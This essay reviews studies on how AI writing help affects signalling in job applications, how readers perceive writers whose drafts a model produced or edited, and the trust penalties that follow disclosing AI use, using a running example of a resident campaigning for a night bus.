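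AI can make writing more informative. Suppose writing a tailored letter in English costs an able applicant from a non-English-speaking country $40 and a weak one $60. If being thought able is worth only $25 to each of them, neither writes. Now suppose AI lowers the cost to $5 for the able applicant but only to $30 for the weak one, who doesn't know what to ask it for. Then only the able applicant writes, and the employer can tell them apart.

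Cowgill and colleagues found some evidence of this. Among writers from non-English-speaking countries, ChatGPT improved experts' pitches more than non-experts', and evaluators judged these writers more accurately on one of two measures. Among writers from English-speaking countries, ChatGPT helped non-experts more. But the study used the 2023 ChatGPT. Current models need much less guidance, so a weak applicant may no longer have to know what to ask for.

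Some kinds of polish may never have been a useful signal. Cui and colleagues cite a study by Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton, in which software that mainly corrected spelling and grammar helped job seekers get hired without making employers less satisfied. If bad grammar had been a reliable sign of bad work, those employers should have been less satisfied. Galdin and Silbert likewise separated general quality, such as clear English and a professional tone, from tailoring to the job post, and found that employers on Freelancer.com paid nothing detectable for general quality. These employers valued evidence that the worker had read the post and thought about it.

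The loss of tailoring as a signal is therefore more serious, and the substitutes for it have drawbacks. Judging workers by their work history favours those who already have one. In Galdin and Silbert's data from before ChatGPT, 71% of the workers had never won a job on the site, and a good proposal was one of the few ways they could stand out. Kusumegi and colleagues fear that editors will fall back on an author's reputation and institution, which would hurt many of the researchers whom AI has helped with their English.

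Checking is fairer to newcomers, but it costs money. Evaluators in the pitch experiment were willing to spend 6% to 9% more, or a little over $2 per pitch, on a background check or market research when the writer could use ChatGPT. Galdin and Silbert suggest short trial hires, which would give newcomers a chance but cost employers money whenever a trial went badly.

Cover letters may also keep some of their value. In *Labor Market Signals*, Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues report two field experiments in which AI improved cover letters, especially those of weaker applicants, but didn't lead to more interviews. AI mostly improved the standard passages, which had little influence on recruiters.

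### Readers who aren't employers

An employer reads a proposal only to learn about the worker. Most readers of an article mainly want its content, so they lose less when the writing stops revealing the writer's abilities.

Signals also matter less when writer and reader want the same thing. Spence (2001) notes in *Signaling in Retrospect and the Informational Structure of Markets* that signals aren't very complicated when both sides want accurate information to get across. A colleague who texts that the 11.40 is cancelled has no reason to deceive anyone, so she doesn't need to prove her sincerity by putting effort into the message. Galdin and Silbert similarly conclude that easier writing can destroy signals when people write to persuade, but can improve the information when they write to inform. For instance, an employer who uses AI to describe a job more fully may attract more suitable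 applicants.

A lot of ordinary reading is closer to hiring than this suggests, because opinion pieces, sales pages and posts by self-described experts all come from people who want something from the reader. Nataliya Wright, who co-wrote the pitch experiment, told Columbia Business School that its findings apply to nearly any field "where persuasion and expertise intersect", including politics. Ruth wants her neighbours on her side, so they have some reason to ask whether she knows what she is talking about.

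They can still get an answer, because some claims are risky to fake even when they are easy to write. Ruth's statement that the bus carries an average of 31 people never took any effort to type. Suppose she gains $25 from appearing to have counted, the council has a one in five chance of checking, and being caught with an invented number would cost her $200 in embarrassment. Inventing the number then has an expected cost of $40, while someone who really counted has nothing to fear from a check. As in Spence's model, the $25 gain lies between the two costs, and AI has changed neither cost.

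This protection works only if the writer has a reputation to lose and knows what is on her page. Someone posting anonymously risks very little by making up a number. And if Ruth posts a page without reading it, fear of embarrassment can't stop her from publishing a false figure she doesn't know is there.

In one respect, readers are worse off than the employers in the simulated market, who got weaker work but paid less for it. A reader who picks a fluent, empty article over a good one saves nothing, since most articles were already free and the good one would have taken the same few minutes to read. She can't check every article before choosing, so she will probably do what the employers did and favour writers she already knows. That works for her, but it makes it harder for a porter publishing her first opinion piece to find readers.

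## Whether edited and approved AI text says what the writer means

A writer who reads an AI-generated page before posting it can at least remove false figures, but defenders of writing with AI usually claim more. They say that once Ruth has read the page, changed what she dislikes and taken responsibility for the rest, the words are hers and mean what they would have meant if she had typed them. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel disagrees, because he sees "a huge cognitive difference" between nodding along to a text and producing one. If he is right, Ruth can approve every line of version D, the page a model wrote from her six bullet points, and still give her neighbours the wrong idea of what she thinks.

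### Approving a sentence and producing one

In a post quoted by Daily Nous, Schwitzgebel explains why he doesn't want AI-written emails about philosophy and why he thinks journals should reject AI-written papers. Readers have little time, so they need some evidence that an argument deserves assessing before they assess it. Publication in a good journal is such evidence, and so is the fact that an expert chose the words. He thinks readers have much less evidence when a model chose the words and the expert gave only "passive after-the-fact assent".

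He expects some to reply that a careful person endorses every word before sending it, and gives two reasons why that isn't enough. First, an approximate word is easy to let through when the sentence is already on the page, whereas someone writing from nothing has to look for the right one. Second, even experts don't know everything that shapes their choice of words, so they can't check a draft for all of it.

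Suppose Ruth would have written "I hope the council thinks again", and the model writes "The council must reverse this decision." She does want the decision reversed, so she leaves the sentence in. A councillor who reads it will probably conclude that she would refuse a compromise, though she would be happy with a bus three nights a week. Ruth could have caught this by asking herself, at each sentence, how she would have put it. That wouldn't reveal influences on her wording that she is unaware of, but the council loses nothing if the model leaves out some of these, such as tiredness or the last thing she read.

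Schwitzgebel also says that human experts "think differently and better than LLMs", and several of the site's readers objected. One pointed out that the mathematician Levent Alpöge had used Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which had stood for 87 years. It is now hard to defend the general claim that experts think better than LLMs, but Schwitzgebel's argument about approval requires only that they think differently. A model might understand bus funding far better than Ruth does and write a wiser page than hers, but the page could still misinform the council about what Ruth thinks.

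Schwitzgebel says the argument "is not a call for blanket rejection" of language models in philosophical writing. Its consequences for journals are less clear than he suggests. Dale Miller, a commenter, argued that a paper's appearance in the journal *Ethics* is already such strong evidence of quality that a human byline adds little. Another commenter replied that it still helps to know whose judgement a paper expresses, because papers vary a great deal even in top journals and the author has usually thought about the topic longer than any referee.

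A third commenter had given Claude a half-written paper to see whether the result would match what they had imagined. Now and then they couldn't follow the reasoning in the text that came back, and had no confidence that there was any. Approval of such passages means very little, even though the paper was the commenter's own.

### A true sentence that misleads

The expert on AI chip smuggling who went through a paragraph by Claude phrase by phrase found a sentence that shows how approval can go wrong. Claude wrote that estimates of the trade range from tens of thousands of high-end chips a year to possibly more than 100,000. The expert grants that this is literally true, but thinks the low estimates are almost certainly wrong and the real number is in the hundreds of thousands.

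A writer who checks only whether the sentence is false will therefore approve it, but a reader who takes the middle of the range will get a figure several times lower than the expert's own estimate. The sentence also gives no year, although smuggling has risen and fallen a lot since the United States introduced its controls in October 2022, and it doesn't define "high-end" chips.

Claude then wrote that even the lower end represents enough computing power "to matter" for capable AI systems. The expert complains that this is uninformative, because in some sense a single chip matters. But if both ends of the range matter, nobody has to decide which end is right. An expert writing the passage would have had to choose a number or admit to not knowing one.

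People in a hurry write "estimates vary" without any help from a model, and this expert did catch the problem. The example doesn't show how often other writers would catch it, or whether it changes what readers believe about them. Answering those questions would require studying many writers and readers.

### What readers concluded about the writers

This part of Röttger and colleagues' research involved 2,939 British writers and 11,091 readers. In the main study, 1,501 writers each gave their views on three political proposals from a pool of 100, which included compulsory Covid-19 vaccination. They responded with a rating, bullet points and a full paragraph, and a model (Claude, ChatGPT or DeepSeek) turned one of these responses into a rival paragraph for the writer to edit. Readers who did not know that AI was involved rated the paragraphs and their writers on 29 measures, from clarity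 to likely income.

Writers edited the AI paragraph in 23% of cases, and the edited version was typically about 96% the same as the original, compared letter by letter. Writers preferred the AI paragraph to their own in 63% of cases and preferred their own in about 16%. The researchers left that 16% out of the main comparison, so the results describe text that people would plausibly have sent.

On a scale from 0 to 100, readers rated people who used AI paragraphs 7.8 points more confident, 4.5 points more extreme, 9.6 points more optimistic and 3.7 points less angry than the same people writing for themselves. The largest change was that the AI paragraphs seemed 23.4 points more informative.

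Readers also guessed at the writers' backgrounds. With AI, the odds that a reader would place a writer in a higher educational group were 5.3 times as high. For example, if 30% of readers would have guessed from a writer's own paragraph that she had a degree, about 69% would guess it from the AI paragraph. The odds of taking the writer for a native English speaker were 4.1 times as high. This might help Ruth if the councillors look down on people with less education or people who aren't native speakers. But she would also sound less like a hospital porter, so the councillors would learn less about who rides the 11.40.

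The 7.8-point shift in confidence is moderate, at roughly a third of the standard deviation (about 24 points) of readers' ratings of how confident the human-written paragraphs sounded. It would be hard to notice in a single letter. But because the shifts tend to go the same way, they don't cancel out when a councillor reads 300 letters. AI raised the perceived confidence of writers who had seemed unsure by 18.3 points, and of those who had already seemed sure by only 2.6, so a councillor would find it harder to tell which residents have doubts.

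People can let this happen without being careless. Suppose Ruth's confidence is 60 out of 100, and she would accept any wording that sounds between 50 and 70. She would approve a draft that sounds like 68 without changing it. If 300 residents approve their letters the same way, the councillor gets 300 letters that each sound eight points too sure. Checking whether a draft is close enough is reasonable, but it can't remove a small error that is always in the same direction.

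### Whether the AI paragraph was closer to the truth

Of the writers who preferred the AI paragraph, 52% (about a third of all cases) said they did so because it reflected their opinion better than their own paragraph did. Their answer is the best evidence for the defenders. They had already finished their own paragraphs, so they weren't choosing the AI's to save effort.

Röttger and colleagues compare the AI paragraph with what the same person wrote alone, but a difference between the two is not necessarily a distortion, because unaided prose can also misstate its author's views. Someone who is certain of her view may write hesitantly about it. A commenter on Schwitzgebel's argument found newer models rather good at working out what people meant but didn't quite manage to say. If a model makes her sound as certain as she is, readers get a more accurate picture of her.

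The writers had answered some of the same questions about themselves, so the researchers could check the readers' impressions against those answers. On average, AI made the impressions less accurate. This matters more to the dispute than the size of the shifts, because it means the models weren't generally correcting false impressions left by clumsy prose. For some writers who struggle to express themselves, the AI paragraph may well have been the more accurate one. People's reports about themselves aren't perfectly accurate either.

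A writer can find that a paragraph expresses her opinion better even though it gives readers a less accurate idea of her, probably because she was checking whether she agreed with the arguments. Readers also judge from the tone how sure she is and what mood she is in, and she may not have been thinking about these. The model could give Ruth a better reason to keep the night bus than any she had thought of, while making her sound like the hospital's finance director. This helps a neighbour who wants the best case for the bus, but not a council trying to find out how porters feel about a minibus.

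### How much the writer gave the model

Defenders of version D would expect a model to represent people better when it has more of their own material. The experiment's four conditions allow a rough test of this. The figures below show the average size of the change, up or down, across the 20 impressions that readers rated from 0 to 100.

| What the model received | Average change in readers' ratings |
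|---|---|
| A rating from 0 to 100 | 10.5 points |
| Bullet points | 10.2 points |
| A full paragraph, to "improve" | 6.0 points |
| A full paragraph, to "rewrite" | 4.8 points |

More involvement helps, but almost all of the improvement comes from the last step, where the person supplies the wording. Listing reasons takes much more thought and involvement than choosing a number, but it reduced the average change by only 0.3 points. This fits Schwitzgebel's view that much of what we learn about a writer from a text comes from the choice of words.

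Ruth would still do better to send six bullet points than a number. A model that receives only a rating has to invent the reasons, a fault that Willison (2026) edits out of software documentation. With bullet points, at least some of the reasons are the writer's own. The readers judged how the writers came across and weren't asked whether the writers held the reasons in their paragraphs. The averages also include gains in clarity and relevance, which most writers want, so not all of the 10.2-point change is harm.

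The two bottom rows are a little surprising, since "rewrite" sounds like the more drastic instruction. Perhaps telling a model to improve a paragraph leads it to make the text more informative and more assured. Either way, a model given a full paragraph still changed how the writer came across.

Each writer got one draft from one prompt and could then edit it, so none of the conditions tested the most careful kind of writing with AI, such as spending four hours rejecting drafts or giving the model two weeks of passenger counts. The writers were also paid participants who would never meet their readers, and people who publish under their own names may edit more. The three models date from the middle of 2025, and newer ones could behave differently. But the three came from different companies and all moved readers' impressions in much the same direction, so the effect probably doesn't depend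 on one company's choices.

### Edits that changed the argument

Asking a model to correct a finished draft should be safer still. Abdulhai and colleagues tested this with 86 essays about self-driving cars that university students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. An expert had commented on each essay, and the student had revised it. The researchers gave three models the original drafts and the comments, with instructions that ranged from making a general revision to correcting only the grammar. They then compared the models' versions with the students' own revisions.

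They used a program that turns each essay into a list of numbers, so that essays with similar meanings get similar numbers. Students' revisions changed the numbers a little and in various directions, while models' revisions changed them more and mostly in the same direction, even when the models were told to make minimal edits. The AI revisions ended up in a region that contained no human essays. The numbers also depend on style, so these changes alone don't prove that the meaning changed.

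The examples are more convincing. One student wrote that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons", so perhaps America is not ready for self-driving cars. When asked to fix the grammar, Claude Haiku wrote that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" but kept the conclusion that America is not ready. This turns the student's reason for waiting into a reason to go ahead. The edit also drops "perhaps" and adds that the country will be ready once it can introduce the cars efficiently, which makes the student sound like a supporter of the cars instead of a doubter.

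In another essay, the student listed four arguments against self-driving cars before concluding in favour of them. When asked for a general revision, GPT-5-mini replaced all four with a remark that the technology is imperfect. The revised essay reaches the same conclusion, but a reader can no longer tell that the student had considered lost business in other industries, or situations in which the car can't decide what to do.

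This result calls for caution for two reasons. The models saw the expert's comments as well as their instructions, and those comments often concerned content, which may have led a model asked to correct only grammar to change more than that. Also, no student approved these edits, so the study shows only what the models did to the essays. The student who wrote the first essay might have spotted the reversal at once, or might have missed it because the sentence kept its shape and most of its words.

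In the same paper's trial, 100 people wrote essays about money and happiness and decided what to submit. Of the 55 who could use the model GPT-4o-mini, 28 had it write less than 40% of their text or none of it, and the other 27 relied on it heavily. Heavy use was associated with a nearly 70% increase in essays that stayed neutral on the topic. Heavy users were also significantly more likely to say that their essay was less creative and not in their voice, but they still submitted it.

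The researchers assigned access to the model at random, but people chose how heavily to use it. Someone with no strong view about money and happiness may be more willing to let a model write the essay, and would have written a more neutral one anyway. Twenty-seven people and one question are also a small basis for a general claim.

The neutral essays seem to contradict the finding that AI makes writers look more extreme. The results probably differ because the models were given different information. In the British experiment, the model was always given the writer's position and argued for it well. In the essay trial, people could ask the model an open question, which models tend to answer by balancing different considerations. If Ruth asks for a case against cutting the night bus, she may sound more determined than she is. If she instead asks whether the council should cut it and lets the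 model write the answer, the text may leave out her own opinion.

Abdulhai and colleagues also looked at peer reviews for a large machine-learning conference in 2026. An earlier analysis had found that models wrote or heavily edited 21% of them. Those reviews gave less weight to whether a paper was clear and significant, and their scores were a point higher on average. Reviewers submitted these as their own judgements. However, lenient or rushed reviewers may be more likely to use AI, so the model may not have caused the higher scores.

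The models that edited the students' essays and the model in the trial were all small, cheap versions. Today's strongest models would probably not reverse a student's reasoning while fixing the grammar. It is less clear that they would preserve how confident the writer sounds, because full-size models changed that too.

### Warnings, instructions and a partial fix

Writers don't want all of these changes. Röttger and colleagues asked the writers in their study to rate, from 0 to 100, how much they agreed that they were okay with AI changing various impressions their writing gave. Agreement averaged 81 for making their writing clearer, but only 35 for making their political views seem more extreme.

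To test whether telling people would help, the researchers recruited another 669 writers and showed some of them a pop-up. These writers had to acknowledge it before editing the AI paragraph and again before choosing between the two. Depending on the group, the pop-up listed two effects that writers tend to dislike, two that they like, or all four. No version reliably changed how often people edited the AI paragraph or how often they preferred it.

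The researchers conclude that ignorance is unlikely to explain why people accept these paragraphs. That goes a bit far, because Ruth can believe that models tend to exaggerate and still see nothing exaggerated in the paragraph in front of her. A better test would be to tell writers how readers had rated the paragraph they had accepted, and then see whether they changed it.

The researchers next tried to fix this by adding 113 words to the prompt, explaining that AI makes people seem more extreme, that most people dislike this, and that the model should preserve the writer's position. The exaggeration fell from 7.4 points to 6.2, a drop small enough to be due to chance.

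What worked was generating ten drafts and having software choose among them. The researchers used the readers' earlier ratings to train two reward models, which are programs that predict how people will score a text. One predicts where readers will place the writer of a draft, from 0 for strongly against a proposal to 100 for strongly in favour. The other looks at the writer's bullet points and predicts where readers would have placed her if she had written the paragraph herself. Since 50 is the midpoint, the distance from 50 measures how extreme she seems. The excess extremity of a draft is

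δ = |predicted position of the draft − 50| − |predicted position of her own paragraph − 50|

The software multiplies the size of δ by 0.688 if the draft is too extreme and by 0.448 if it is too moderate, because more writers objected to seeming too extreme. It then picks the draft with the lowest result.

Suppose Ruth's bullet points suggest that readers would place her at 70. A draft that sounds like 85 has a δ of 35 − 20 = 15 and scores 10.3. A draft that sounds like 66 has a δ of 16 − 20 = −4 and scores 1.8, so the software picks it. A draft at 30 would score a perfect 0 even though it argues for the other side, so the method relies on the bullet points to keep the model on Ruth's side.

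This cut the exaggeration from 7.4 points to 3.4, but writers also preferred the AI paragraph to their own less often, in 48.8% of cases instead of 58.9%. Writers liked seeming more confident and clearer, and the chosen drafts reduced both gains by about 27%. Readers who find a writer extreme also tend to find her confident and clear, so a draft that makes her seem less extreme usually makes her seem less confident and clear too.

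Röttger and colleagues conclude from this that companies will have little incentive to build less distorting tools. They are probably right about companies that judge a model by how often users pick its text. But for a writer who cares about being understood, removing more than half of the exaggeration seems worth that drawback. The reward models were useful because they could predict how strangers would take a draft, which is hard for its author to judge. Ruth could learn much the same thing by asking a neighbour to read her page before she posts it and say what the writer seems to want.

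### Trust and persuasion

The same researchers tested whether these impressions affect what readers do. In one study, 802 new readers played a game in which they received 20p and could pass any of it to the writer of a paragraph they had read. They were told that the writer would receive three times the amount and could send some back, so passing on more money was a sign of trust. Writers received 1.56p more on average for AI paragraphs than for human ones. In the other study, 7,996 readers gave their view of a proposal before and after reading a paragraph about it. The AI paragraphs moved them 1.41 points further on a 100-point scale.

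Both effects depended on how much the AI had changed readers' impressions of that writer. Where it had changed them least, the advantage was 0.58p in the game, and there was no detectable advantage in persuasion. Where it had changed them most, the advantages were 2.49p and 2.87 points. The researchers infer that the effects come from distortion rather than from AI help as such.

Their own data make another explanation quite likely. The AI changed readers' impressions most when the person's own paragraph was weak, and the measure of distortion includes how clear and informative a paragraph seems. Many of the pairs with the most distortion will therefore pair a poor paragraph with a much better one, which readers would have good reason to find more persuasive. If Ruth's neighbour changes her mind because the page explains the hospital's shift times clearly, nobody has misled her, but if she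 does so because Ruth sounds like a confident graduate, her trust rests on an impression that the model created. The experiments don't show how much of the effect is of each kind.

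## How readers judge writers they know used AI

The readers who trusted AI paragraphs slightly more than human ones did not know that AI had written them. Readers who do know usually think less of the writer, even when the text is identical. This fall in trust or esteem is the disclosure penalty. Dozens of experiments have found it in some form. Some measure what readers think of the writer's character, some measure what they think of the text, and a few measure whether the text still changes anyone's mind. If Ruth adds a line to her page saying that AI helped her write it, her neighbours may think she is lazy but still want to keep the night bus.

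### An apology with a label

In *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication*, Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues (2025) asked people to imagine organising a neighbourhood event with help from a friend called John. People at the next community meeting criticise the event harshly, and John texts an apology. Some participants saw a label under the message stating that parts of it "were written with the help of AI". The researchers wanted to know whether the label makes people think less of John or only give his apology less weight.

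They used a measure called the signal-validity ratio. Each reader rates, from 1 to 9, how likely a warm person would be to write as John did, and then how likely a cold person would be to do so. The ratio is

signal validity for warmth = warm rating / (warm rating + cold rating)

If a reader answers 9 and 3, the ratio is 0.75, and the message is some evidence that John is warm. If she gives the same number twice, the ratio is 0.5, and the message isn't evidence either way. For a reader who had no idea beforehand what John was like, the ratio works roughly like the probability that he is warm, given the message.

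Without a label, the apology averaged 0.75, and a message in which John blamed the reader for the failed event averaged 0.39. With the label, both averaged 0.50. This first study had only 119 participants, and the change for the blaming message was small enough to be due to chance.

A second study, with 280 people, added a thank-you message and a brag, and readers directly rated how warm John seemed on a scale from 1 to 7.

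| Message | No label | AI label |
|---|---|---|
| Thanks | 5.59 | 4.76 |
| Apology | 5.83 | 4.75 |
| Brag | 4.08 | 4.31 |
| Blame | 4.08 | 4.22 |

Warmth ratings fell only for the two kind messages, whereas all four should have fallen if readers took AI use as a sign of coldness. The gap between the apology and the blame shrank by about 70%, from 1.75 points to 0.53, as you would expect if readers gave less weight to the message, whatever it said. These results show that a label hurts a kind message more than an unpleasant one. They don't show that it makes an unpleasant message seem nicer, because the small rises for the brag and the blame could be chance.

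The same explanation doesn't work for competence. John's average competence rating fell from 4.70 to 4.09 with the label, and the fall didn't clearly depend on the kind of message. When Khadpe and colleagues asked people why John had used AI, about half of the reasons they gave were that he needed help finding the words. Very few thought that he didn't care about his reader. So while the label made the message weaker evidence of John's warmth, people took the label itself as evidence that he wasn't good with words. That seems a reasonable conclusion, since the text was only four sentences long.

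### Love letters and schedules

How harshly people judge AI use depends heavily on the task. The University of Kent's *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence* describes six studies by Scott Claessens, Jim Everett and a colleague, in which 3,935 British participants judged people who used AI for tasks ranging from computer code to wedding vows. Participants thought people who used it for personal messages were less caring, less authentic, less trustworthy and lazier. Collins reports in *Using AI for love letters can backfire, new study finds* that they were far less critical of someone who had used it for a recipe or a schedule.

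The researchers conclude that people take the saved effort as a sign of how much someone cares about the task. This explains why using AI for a love letter bothers people more than using it for a schedule, even when it saves the same amount of work, since people don't expect anyone to care about a schedule.

AI users got worse ratings than people who hadn't used AI, even when they finished the task themselves, had good reasons for using AI, and were honest about it. This comparison doesn't show whether being honest improved their ratings. In another study, described in Setionago's (2026) *Study reveals a double standard in how we view AI-assisted communication*, people compared open AI use directly with secret use and preferred open use.

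Earlier experiments on condolences and apologies fit this pattern. Khadpe and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Liu and colleagues in which people who sent condolences seemed less warm if AI appeared to have helped. *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (Zhu and Molnar, 2025) cites a study by Glikson and Asscher in which readers found an AI-assisted apology less sincere and were less willing to forgive the sender. These effects were smaller when the sender had used AI only to translate the apology or correct its grammar.

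*Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues, 2026) tested six kinds of writing on 261 Japanese participants. Each person read a text and rated its author. The researchers then told them that some percentage of the text, from 0 to 100, was AI-generated or AI-edited, highlighted those sentences, and asked for new ratings. In fact, a model had written all the texts and the highlighted sentences were picked at random, so differences in ratings between the percentages reflect only what participants had been told.

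The higher the percentage, the more the writer lost in trustworthiness, caring, competence and likability. On most of these measures, the losses were largest for messages to friends, such as a thank-you letter or encouragement for someone in hospital. Compared with writers of descriptive texts such as an encyclopedia entry, people writing to friends lost about a third of a point more on trustworthiness and half a point more on caring, on a seven-point scale. They lost about 0.3 points less on competence, perhaps because people don't read a friend's letter to judge the friend's ability.

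In 132 of the 929 comments explaining their ratings, participants called the style mechanical or unnatural. They had already rated the author after reading the same sentences, so if the style lowered their opinion only the second time, the highlighting had probably changed how they read it. Another 103 comments were about the author's lack of effort or agency, and three quarters of those came from people who had been told that AI was responsible for at least half of the text. The most common theme, with 183 comments, was that the author had used AI appropriately.

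Asking people to rate an author, mentioning AI, and then asking again more or less invites them to change their answer, so ratings probably dropped more than they would in ordinary reading. The differences between kinds of writing are more trustworthy, since participants were asked in the same way each time.

### Made-up senders

Most of these experiments use vignettes, short invented situations that people are asked to imagine. A reader who has never met John can judge him only by his message, so anything that weakens the message matters a great deal. If a ratio of 0.75 means that a warm person is three times as likely as a cold one to send the apology, a reader who starts out 50% sure that John is warm will be 75% sure after reading it. She will stay at 50% if an AI label makes the apology useless as evidence. If she has known him for ten years and starts at 95%, the apology raises this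 only to about 98%, so the label lowers her final estimate by about three points instead of 25.

On the other hand, an imagined letter can't hurt anyone much. Collins mentions a newlywed who was deeply hurt to discover that her partner had used ChatGPT for his wedding vows, and who wrote about it on Reddit. She knew him far better than any participant knew John, but she had much more reason to care whether he meant what he said. Vignettes may therefore exaggerate the penalty for a routine message between friends and understate it for the messages that matter most.

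### Whether effort explains the penalty

Zhu and Molnar ran a second experiment in which 654 Americans judged messages such as an apology for a cancelled dinner and a dating profile. Dolan (2026), in *People remain "blissfully ignorant" of AI use in everyday messages*, reports that participants who knew the text was AI-generated thought the sender had spent less time and mental effort on it, and that it reflected the sender's feelings less accurately. In the statistical analysis, mental effort and accuracy together completely explained the lower ratings of the sender. But the same people rated the effort, the accuracy and the sender, so participants who disliked the sender may have marked down all three.

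Readers assume that AI writing takes almost no time. In *Know Your Author*, Todasco and Cesare (2026) showed 254 Americans one of two stories of about 200 words. Claude had written both, but participants saw a human author's name, Claude's name, or neither. Their typical estimate of the time spent writing and refining the story was 148 minutes when it was attributed to the human and 6 minutes when it was attributed to Claude. An AI label would probably lead readers to greatly underestimate the four hours Ruth spent prompting in the imagined example.

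However, the label hardly affected how people rated the stories. On a combined seven-point measure of creativity, enjoyment, originality and willingness to recommend, the average was 4.72 with the human name and 4.52 with Claude's, a difference that could be due to chance. With no name, the average was 4.37.

Participants who thought a story had taken longer also enjoyed it more, even among those who knew it was by Claude. Todasco and Cesare see this as support for the "effort heuristic", the habit of judging quality by how much work something seems to have taken. But people who like a story may also assume that somebody worked on it. The flat ratings make this quite plausible, because if beliefs about effort strongly influenced enjoyment, ratings should have fallen when the estimate dropped from two and a half hours to six minutes.

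*The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* (2026), a much larger project with 16 experiments and more than 27,000 participants, did find a penalty for creative writing. It concludes that the penalty is "sticky", persisting across kinds of writing and several attempts to reduce it. PsyPost reports that in two of the experiments, the researchers tested whether knowing about the AI gave readers mixed feelings, and found that it only made them more negative. These results don't really conflict with the smaller study's, because 254 people are too few to detect a small effect, and the gap of 0.2 points may well be real.

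### Whether the argument suffers too

A lower opinion of the writer doesn't necessarily make an argument less convincing. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, gave 1,601 Americans an AI-generated message about a public policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model wrote it, others that a human policy expert did, and the rest nothing. The messages moved people's views by 9.74 percentage points on average, and the labels made no significant difference.

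So if Ruth's page makes a good case for the bus, her neighbours may think less of her for using AI but still come to agree with her. She can't be certain, because PsyPost notes that the messages were deliberately factual and logical, and that the data come from 2024. A page that relied on her own experience might lose more of its persuasive effect.

News stories do seem to lose more from disclosure. UVA Darden's *AI disclosure dilemma* describes two experiments, with over 4,000 participants, in which labelling a story as AI-generated reduced trust in it by 7 to 14 percentage points. One likely reason is that readers can judge an argument about student athletes for themselves, but have to trust a report that a bridge has collapsed. The experiments also measured different things, and people can distrust a source that still influences them. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI,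 but not its influence* found that explicit warnings made people trust a flattering chatbot a little less but had little effect on whether they followed its advice.

The AI label in the news experiments reduced trust in true and false stories alike, so it didn't help readers tell them apart. The Debrief reports on another study, in which disclosing AI use made correct information less credible and misinformation more credible. One surprising finding isn't enough to rely on, but neither study suggests that readers can use an AI label to spot falsehoods.

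In one study of research abstracts, readers who knew how AI had been used tended to prefer the version it had edited. In *LLM or Human?*, Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026) gave 69 people with a background in machine learning three versions of the same abstract: the human-written original, one that a model had edited, and one that a model had written from the full paper. Participants preferred the edited version 45% of the time, and each of the others a little over a quarter of the time. The edited version's share was 55% among participants who knew how each version was written, while no version had a clear lead among those who didn't.

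These experiments suggest that readers who know a writer used AI mostly think less of the writer. They also think less of the text if they must rely on the writer's word or want to feel that a person is speaking to them, but their opinion of it changes little if they can judge it for themselves.

### Admitting it or being found out

Readers who don't know whether a writer used AI could take the possibility into account. Zhu and Molnar express this as a weighted average:

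impression = P(human) × impression if human + P(AI) × impression if AI

Suppose a reader would give the sender of a thank-you email 6 out of 7 if she knew he wrote it, and 4 if she knew a model did. If she thinks there is a 25% chance that a model wrote it, she should give him 5.5.

In their first experiment, which had 647 participants, readers who were told nothing about AI judged the sender as favourably as those who knew that a person had written the message, as though there were no chance that AI had written it. Even when the researchers pointed out that the message might be AI-generated, readers' impressions stayed closer to those of a sender known to have written the message than to those of one known to have used AI. Yet 46% of the participants had used AI to write messages in the previous two weeks.

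*Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) notes that distrust tends to appear in places where readers believe that some texts are AI-generated and some aren't, such as Amazon's bookshop. The participants in the abstracts study who didn't know the source also became suspicious. One blamed a model for "unnecessarily complicated phrases" that a person had written, while another thought a model's work was that of "a well educated researcher". Only three of the 33 guesses about fully AI-generated abstracts were right.

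Akpinar and colleagues describe readers who weren't told the source of the abstracts as "authenticity detectives", whereas readers who knew the source paid more attention to the evidence and results. But the researchers had asked the uninformed readers to guess who wrote each abstract, which caused some of the detective work. On a scale from −2 to 2, average trust was higher among informed readers for the human abstracts (0.78 against 0.38) and the edited ones (0.83 against 0.28). It was almost the same in both groups for the fully AI-generated abstracts (0.54 against 0.51), though the researchers conclude that openness increases trust even in these.

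Disclosing AI use at work seems to reduce trust. *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) found that people trusted someone less after learning that they had used AI. This held across 13 experiments with over 5,000 participants, according to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*. The researchers attribute the effect to a loss of legitimacy, the sense that someone is working in a proper and accepted way. Trust fell however the disclosure was worded, and whether it was voluntary or mandatory.

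In a University of Arizona article about their research, two researchers say their findings suggest that being found out using AI reduces trust even more than disclosing it. *The disclosure dilemma* (2025) reports an experiment with 1,500 people on public health messages. When the sender disclosed AI use at the start, readers found the message less credible and retained 17% less of the information, but the institution kept its credibility. When the AI use came out afterwards, readers lost trust in the institution.

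Whether admitting AI use protects a writer's reputation therefore depends on how likely she is to be found out. Suppose Ruth's neighbours would trust her 10 points less if she admitted using AI, and 25 points less if she were exposed. If she cares only about her reputation, she does better to admit it when the chance of exposure is above 40%. Readers of everyday messages rarely suspect AI use, so the real chance is often much lower, which is a problem for any rule that relies on writers to disclose it.

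### Familiarity and background

The penalty might fade as more people use AI themselves, but so far there is only modest evidence of this. Zhu and Molnar ran their second experiment seven months after the first and got the same results, though that is a short time. In an article for The Conversation, Molnar writes that people who used AI at least every other day penalised disclosed use only slightly less than those who rarely or never used it. The frequent users were also no more likely to suspect AI use when nobody had mentioned it.

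Nakano and colleagues found that readers who knew more about AI were more tolerant of its use, but the kind of writing mattered more. In the fiction study, people with a favourable view of AI were more willing to recommend the stories labelled as Claude's. *How Does the Disclosure of AI Assistance Affect the Perceptions of Writing?* (2024) found that people who were confident in their own writing were more likely to lower their rating of a text after learning that AI had helped write it.

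All of these results compare different people at one time. Someone who uses AI every day may have liked it from the beginning, so her tolerance doesn't show that using AI would make a sceptic more tolerant. Researchers would have to follow the same readers for several years to find that out.

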